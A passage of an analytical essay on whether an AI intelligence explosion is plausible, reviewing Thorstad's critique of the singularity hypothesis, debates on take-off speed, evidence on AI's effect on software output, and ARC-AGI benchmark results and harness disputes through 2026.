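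Thorstad begins with how much growth the singularity hypothesis requires. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This growth would also have to be sustained. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Since most very fast growth levels off like this, he considers the singularity hypothesis implausible from the start and asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

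How implausible it seems depends on which part of the past one compares it with. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, notes that some analyses find accelerating growth in the world economy over the very long run. For someone who accepts those analyses, more acceleration would just continue the pattern. The burden of proof therefore doesn't decide much by itself, and Thorstad's case rests mainly on four obstacles:

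- Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s less than one, after adjusting for inflation. The cause lies in the problems, so artificial researchers would face it too.
- One slow component can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of a job took no time at all and the last tenth took as long as before, the job would get only ten times faster.
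- Physical limits close off some routes. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten atoms across, and packing in more of them creates problems with heat and energy.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

These obstacles are stronger evidence against the claim Thorstad criticizes than against the everyday claim. A tenfold speed-up would fall short of making machines a million times more intelligent, but it would still fit ten years of progress into one.

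The evidence from games is also hard to interpret, because the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent, and one rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

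David Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that one case from the earliest days of computing can't support a claim about many successive generations. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. These objections are convincing and leave the thesis with very little support, though they don't show that it is false.

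Thorstad argues that several of Bostrom's scenarios in *Superintelligence* are plausible but too modest to produce an intelligence explosion. An AI might well improve by reading the entire Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that library and has made only limited gains from it. In Thorstad's view, other scenarios, such as a single software insight that immediately produces superintelligence, merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

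One disagreement is about the arithmetic in Bostrom's model, where intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. Bostrom supposes that AI's capacity was doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which implies that difficulty fell in inverse proportion to capacity. Once AI supplies the effort, a machine twice as intelligent provides twice the effort and faces half the difficulty, so it improves four times as fast. Under these assumptions, intelligence would become infinite at a finite date.

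Thorstad replies that effort was not constant. The research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The eighteenfold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad thinks. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, and so did the number added each year. If a transistor counted as a unit of intelligence, the effort per unit would have fallen greatly, and Bostrom's curve would still go to infinity, though somewhat later. If intelligence instead rose by equal steps as transistor counts doubled, each step took more effort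 than the last, and the curve fails. The dispute therefore depends on how one measures intelligence. Thorstad suggests in a footnote that Chollet's definition might work, but neither side has a measure that the other accepts.

### Replies to Thorstad

Another reply to Thorstad counts research labour instead of measuring intelligence. The commenter on *Summary* who raised long-run growth thinks that the best arguments for an explosion take this form. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that less than 7. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, the times would be 12, 18 and 27 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the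 first. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore not enough, because he also has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the supply of researchers.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author develop a model of this kind and distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from the strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety, and they also think recent evidence makes the strong version plausible.

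A reader of their announcement questioned whether doubling the computing power would double the research effort, since copies of one AI don't bring new ideas and backgrounds as new colleagues do. One of the two authors replied that copies of an imaginary engineer, Ava, could retrain and think of new things, while a company hiring the same number of people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected a whole company of Avas to share the same blind spots. This doubt seems reasonable, and developers could test it by comparing many copies of one model with a mixture of different models.

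In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad dislikes talk of a weak hypothesis, which he describes as the view that AI will become more intelligent, though not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level far beyond ours. He regards this as backpedalling from what earlier writers said, and as a different claim that needs its own discussion. He also grants that some models contradict his conclusions.

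Thorstad is right that Good and Bostrom predicted more than years of progress in months, but that doesn't make the smaller claim less plausible. It could be true without endless acceleration or machines a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad's paper therefore answers Bostrom well but only partly answers the claim about fluid reasoning.

### What measurement could overturn

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises another objection of principle, which Chalmers had also discussed. Exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale, so whether growth looks explosive depends on how it is measured. This doesn't affect a claim about dates, because changing the scale changes the machines' scores but not when they are built.

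Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a fundamental upper limit, one of several arguments listed in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Physics surely sets some limit, but it would prevent an explosion only if it were close to human level, and we can't determine where it lies from principle alone. Yampolskiy examined all six of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and reached similar conclusions, though he leaned more towards a singularity happening.

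None of the objections of principle rules out years of progress in months. Several empirical ones might:

| Objection | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises |
| Other inputs run short | Progress speeds up although chips, data and human work do not grow to match |
| Experiments take too long | Developers find useful tests that finish quickly |
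| More computing power brings little extra ability | AI's research ability keeps pace with the computing power behind it |
| The ceiling is close | AI far surpasses people at research and continues to improve |

The writer Ramez Naam also takes a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that in sixty years nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, and that experiments designed to produce it have levelled off after one or two cycles. He adds that yearly gains on a broad test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

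The record has also changed since El Louadi wrote. Salvaggio, who does not believe in an intelligence explosion, reports that the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic in November 2026 and attributed most of a recent acceleration in its models' benchmark scores to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. People were still in charge of that AI-assisted research, so it falls well short of what El Louadi was asking for. Even an unbroken record of failures would be weak evidence about machines with human-level fluid reasoning unless some of the systems that failed had such reasoning.

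## The case for acceleration spread over years

Some people expect AI to speed up its own development a great deal, but over years and in many places at once. On this view, the economy will change visibly well before any machine matches a human researcher, and an intelligence explosion will have no clear starting date.

### Many inventors

The economist Robin Hanson defended an early version of this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for one AI system's sudden rise from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful.

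Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this position, many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, building on each other's work, as when gears led to the steam engine and then to the railway. A firm with a better steam engine could make a lot of money, but it still bought its iron and coal from others, and rivals could copy its design. Hanson thought a capable AI would likewise need a very large number of separate improvements, which different firms would make, sell and copy. A firm that improved one part quickly would still rely on other firms for the rest, so its system could not get far ahead.

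Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a few deep insights could replace many small improvements. Yudkowsky thought they could, and that the first project to find those insights might not need to trade with anyone. An economist writing for Econlib sided with Hanson on this point but was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence so seriously.

Hanson was right that modern AI would grow out of many improvements by different groups. His prediction that no one would get far ahead is less certain. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues against a fast take-off, but it also describes two or three laboratories becoming an oligopoly, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

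Even if Hanson is right that nobody will get far ahead of the others, everyone might still advance very fast. In 1998 Hanson modelled an economy in which firms could run scanned human brains as software, and concluded that it would double in size within months.

### Christiano's test for a slow take-off

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, gave the gradual view its best-known form. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world's economies produce. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano expected this pattern, and also expected it at other speeds, for example a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two.

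Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and that a somewhat worse version of extremely powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. AI that raises growth to, say, 50% a year should therefore come before AI that can double world output in a year. Christiano thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

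The same reasoning applies to AI research. An AI that is only fairly good at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it, and will already speed up research. Suppose that automating each successive fifth of AI research would take two years at the human pace, and that automated work takes no time. Once machines do the first fifth, the second step takes only four fifths of two years, the third takes three fifths, and so on. The five steps take about 24, 19, 14, 10 and 5 months, or six years instead of ten. Before the last step begins, research is already running at five times its original speed. Full automation then looks much less like the start of the acceleration, though the last step in this example still takes only about five months.

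Christiano thought the best argument for a fast take-off was that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees with similar brains, which suggests that a small improvement in AI might have a huge effect. But he replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so they would get most of the value out of a weaker system before they built a stronger one.

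This is a good reply as long as weaker systems are useful, and AI coding systems clearly are. It fails if the decisive learning method looks useless until it is nearly finished, as Steven Byrnes believes. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern of gradual improvement, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast take-off at about one in three.

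### How fast a slow take-off would be

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Even if the growth rate doubled every year, from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 160%, the take-off would count as slow under Christiano's test. World output would be nine times as large after those six years, an increase that would take about 75 years at today's rate.

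Economic history mostly fits the slow pattern. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution did not qualify. The two exceptions are rough guesses because nobody kept accounts in those millennia.

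Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a take-off that lasts decades or centuries, and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years. Much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate in Bostrom's sense.

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long such a take-off would last. He measured it from AI that can do 20% of the tasks people do, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He guessed that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is the computing power used in training after adjusting for better algorithms. In his model, companies spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research. In the median result, the 10,000-fold increase takes three years, an average of more than 20-fold a year. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* adds that the model reaches significantly superhuman AI within one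 more year, and compares the process to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but steep.

Acceleration in AI can show up late in world output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could advance gradually for years while the part of the economy it drives stays too small to notice. If that part is 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold in a year, it adds less than 1% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 9%, and the one after that adds 90%. A takeoff could therefore be gradual inside the AI industry and still fail Christiano's test.

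Christiano's test also does not settle the claim about fluid reasoning, because AI could make years of progress within months during a four-year doubling of the economy. The test is also consistent with growth speeding up for a while and then holding steady at a higher rate.

### People and organizations set the pace

By 2026 the disagreement had partly moved from AI itself to its effects. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extreme risks now expect human-level AI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring take-off by progress in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work in 2028.

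Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society is transformed will depend more on how fast people and institutions change than on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

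Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They complain that sceptics tend to stop there, and ask whether trials could also become faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers. In their view, people can ease such bottlenecks, but doing so takes time and political work.

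Software development is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because AI has already changed it more than almost any other kind of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier to compare three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

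With all three, developers recorded 180% more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. They put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. The gains shrink at almost every stage in between:

| Stage of the work | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
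| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and below 1 the scarcer of the two sets the pace. As an illustration, if code and human effort start out equally important to a stage and both start at 1, their estimate implies that

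output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common in three of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data cannot show which.

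This is strong evidence that speeding up one task need not increase finished output much, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because the bottleneck has already eased somewhat. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. Demirer and colleagues say that further gains will depend partly on whether AI writes code that needs less review or takes over the later stages itself. The study also leaves out software that companies build only for internal use, which includes most of the code that matters for AI research.

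### An explosion inside a laboratory

People who expect a rapid explosion can accept nearly all of this and reply that an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for customers, regulators or clinical trials. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from their wider effects, which depend on adoption.

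Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which a shortage of computing power has not yet held back, rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. Shortages could still appear later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

Kapoor and colleagues answer this reply with a separate argument about research itself. Most of their points about institutions do not address the reply, because they concern what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can easily check the result, and most tests of self-improvement use such tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Owen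 and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement.

These results show that one part of the feedback loop was still weak in 2026, but that could change. Kapoor and colleagues say they take self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the tests with better models. An AI with human-level fluid reasoning might remove this weakness.

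A more direct argument is that AI laboratories need the wider economy. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes the writer Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. A company can measure whether a change raises a test score, but it may need real use to find out whether the AI has become more useful. ronbodkin included this difficulty in a forecasting model. If AI's judgement about real usefulness improves as fast as its judgement about what will work at larger scale, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If its judgement about usefulness improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. On these assumptions, dependence on the real world delays such AI by 20 months, which is much shorter than many people who talk about bottlenecks expect.

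### What the gradual view predicts

If take-off is gradual, AI should speed up AI research noticeably while people still do much of the work, and the speed-up should grow as AI takes over more of it. A long acceleration would surprise someone who expects no runaway, and such an early and large one would surprise someone who expects a missing ingredient, as Byrnes does. The evidence so far fits the gradual view, since AI sped up research at Anthropic while people were still in charge.

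Hanson's version also implies that competing companies will stay fairly close together, because each can copy or buy what the others discover. If one company got years ahead of every rival, that would be strong evidence against his version.

Christiano makes a bolder prediction about the economy, that world output will double over four years before AI becomes powerful enough to double it in one. This now looks doubtful, because growth is nowhere near the required 19% a year, while forecasters expect very powerful AI much sooner than they used to. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

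Christiano's expectations have shortened too. Interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reason, that automation could rapidly increase "the quality and quantity of labor" that goes into AI research. He described the same mechanism in 2018, with AI helping with research before it can do all of it. But if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within the following year, the take-off would be fast by Christiano's own test, because no four-year doubling would have come first.

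## How AI compares with people at fluid reasoning

The claim assumes a machine that reasons about unfamiliar problems as well as people do. Most of the evidence on whether such a machine exists comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests developed from visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 with his definition of intelligence. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The best AI systems scored below 1% on the newest version in March 2026 and 100% in November, but people disagree about what the 100% score means.

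### Puzzles on a grid

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output grid for a new input, and gets two attempts.

Suppose every input shows several blue shapes and every output shows just one of them, now red. In the first pair the remaining shape is the largest, so the rule might be to keep the largest shape. In the second pair it is the smallest, so the rule can't depend on size. The solver then notices that both remaining shapes have a hole in the middle and none of the others do. The third pair fits this rule, so she picks out the shape with a hole in the new input and colours it red. She needs no knowledge beyond what small children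 have about objects, shapes and counting.

Language models were bad at fluid reasoning for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of the ARC-AGI test in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

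ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The winner of the 2025 public competition scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, with the best models from Google and Anthropic within a few points. The two people who tried the first version's hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

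### Games without instructions

A task in ARC-AGI-3 is a small video game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a board of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a handful of keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

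The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. New players have to press keys to find out what moves, then work out where to go, what a guard does and how the patrols travel. In later levels, they have to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Of the 13 people who tried the game, nine finished all nine levels.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model played tu93 when it could also write and run code. Astra began with a program that found routes through the maze. It added rules for combat when it met guards, then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on the board. Like the puzzle solver with the shapes, Astra formed guesses and dropped those that failed, but it also had to choose actions that would produce the evidence. The human players had no code or scratch pad, so this run shows what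 the model and its tools can do together.

Scores depend on how few actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If a typical person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needed 100, it would get 1%, but the testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person. Using fewer actions than a typical person earns a small bonus, but no game can count for more than 100%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third.

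A model that passed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, would therefore score 6.7%. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, so they made very little progress. A model that completed every level but used 26% more actions than a typical person would score about 63%, close to Astra's score in one of its two main tests.

### One model, two scores

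A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model each new board, sends back the model's action and controls how much of the past the model can see. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026. With a harness that used OpenAI's own settings, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it scored 99.9%.

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and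 replaced the cut-off with compaction (summarising the earlier part of a long session), the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize kept the harness (the software around a model) bare because engineers can build a lot of human insight into it. The test would then measure the engineers' insight instead of the model's reasoning. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help on a variant of one game and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built with a few public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

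OpenAI's two settings are different, because the company uses them in its ordinary products and they contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, provided that the testers report settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score:

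| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The right-hand column is better for comparing AI with people. Someone playing tu93 remembers why she tried the last three moves. If an examiner wiped her memory after each key press and left her only her notes, her score would partly measure how well she takes notes. The left-hand column is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should do well even with the standard harness. But a company that uses AI for research will choose whichever settings work best.

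Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. With the standard harness and maximum effort, it scored 34 points lower. OpenAI's explanation doesn't easily account for this, since a model that does no private reasoning has little of it to keep. Perhaps Astra reasoned in its visible replies, or most of the gain came from compaction.

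The score did not necessarily come from the harness alone. Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, on games that the designers made easier than the hidden ones. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol with the standard harness. Constantin rightly objects to a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different set-ups.

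### What counts as human level

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, in the sense that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about ten members of the public tried each game, and that games finished by fewer than two of them were left out of the test. No one had to solve them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two out of 14 finished the hardest.

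ARC Prize sets the human number of actions for each level at the median among the people who completed it. It originally used the second-best player, but changed this because one lucky run could set the standard. The median excludes people who got stuck, so the average person would score below 100%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but it is plausible given how many people failed to finish. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was within ten points of the average tester in July, and Astra was far above the average tester in September.

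Astra also learned from less experience than a typical person. With OpenAI's settings at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

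This comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better relative to people than they are. The testers paid people $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, and asked them to wrap up after about 20 minutes on any one game. People therefore had reason to press a key and see what happened rather than think for two minutes to save a move. Models had no similar reason to hurry, and their thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. People who wanted to save moves could probably have used fewer. Still, the correction would have to be large to close a gap of a half, and even then people and models would only be level.

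### Practice and familiarity

ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles secret, so a model can't recall the answers, but it can practise on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an easy method in which a developer has a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a puzzle the model hasn't seen may still resemble one it has practised. In that case, solving it takes crystallized skill more than fluid reasoning.

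Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Its training data clearly included ARC data, though Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this raised its score.

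Small networks that presumably can't do anything else have scored moderately well on the grid puzzles, so such a score can come from skill at grid puzzles alone. A network with seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and no pretraining on text reached 45% on the first version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score in the 2025 competition, although that competition used a different set of puzzles.

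ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against training for the test. Of its 135 games, 110 are hidden, and the designers made the hidden ones deliberately unlike the public ones. They counted a new game as too similar to another if a single program that solved both would be much shorter than two separate programs combined. Still, every game uses the same board and much the same keys, and outsiders can't check whether a company has trained its models on thousands of its own imitations. Some familiarity with the format is fair, though, because the human testers tried about nine games in a session and must have learned what to expect.

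AI's recent results in mathematics are hard to attribute entirely to practice. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team links the year's results to two proofs: OpenAI's on the equations of fluid flow under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Neither proof was in the training data, because nobody had found one before. Both models knew a great deal of mathematics, so the proofs don't show fluid reasoning in isolation, but a system that could only repeat practised methods would have been unlikely to find them.

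### What a game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By that measure the machine reasons as well as a person at about 27 times the price, which matters for the second premise of the claim, that copies of human-level reasoning are cheap. (More thinking didn't always cost more. With the standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost nearly twice as much as the run with maximum effort, and scored lower.)

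Such prices have fallen quickly before. In late 2025 Poetiq, a small company, used Gemini 3 Pro with its own software to score 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for $31 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by Christmas Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each, using a newer OpenAI model.

The annual competition shows how much further costs might drop, because entrants get limited hardware and no internet connection. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen at 91.25%, and that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

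*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry that ran on an openly available Chinese language model. The model was compressed enough to play the games on a single professional graphics card in nine hours, and the entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents tried short bursts of actions, wrote down which rules they had confirmed or ruled out, and saved useful code for later. Frieder credits many small design choices rather than a single breakthrough.

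The entrants built these systems for the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of general reasoning than Astra's are. The scores are better evidence of what it costs to run such systems. Nine months after the best models had failed almost completely at these games, an open model could play most of them well on one graphics card.

### New tests and remaining gaps

AI took about five years to catch up with people on ARC-AGI-1 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. Each time it catches up, the foundation releases a harder test. Critics could reasonably object that if the test changes whenever AI passes it, AI will always appear to fall short. Chollet replies that the series is meant to change this way. In his view, AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

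The third version seems to measure something that the first two missed. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Finding out what to look at evidently differs from working out a rule from examples that somebody else has picked. Some of the difference in scores may come from the harness, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the best models had overcome it by then.

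Chollet's standard is stricter than an intelligence explosion would require. Long after AI had become an excellent researcher, people could still be finding simple tasks it couldn't do, as long as research didn't depend on those tasks. The kinds of gaps that remain therefore matter more than whether any remain.

The games don't test models' vision, for example, because models receive each board as text, one symbol per cell, while people look at a picture. A model that often misread images could still get a perfect score. But vision is separate from reasoning, and a researcher who works with code and numbers can manage without good vision, though poor vision would be a bigger handicap in a laboratory.

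Invention is harder to judge because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It calls Astra a major advance but does not consider it artificial general intelligence. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones. Fluid reasoning includes noticing that a puzzle is worth solving as well as solving an unfamiliar one, and existing tests measure only the solving.

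As far as these tests can measure, the best AI systems reached human-level fluid reasoning in the autumn of 2026. They solve short, self-contained problems with clear feedback at least as well as the average person, though at a higher price. If that ability alone were enough to cause a rapid intelligence explosion, the effects should begin to appear within months.

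## Whether fluid reasoning is enough to do AI research

The best AI systems can now work out unfamiliar games about as well as people can, but improving AI takes more than this kind of reasoning. Premise 1 of the claim holds if reasoning at that level, combined with everything else these systems already have, is enough to do AI research. Some people argue that much of this research needs very little fluid reasoning. If so, an explosion could begin without human-level fluid reasoning.

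### How reasoning and knowledge build on each other

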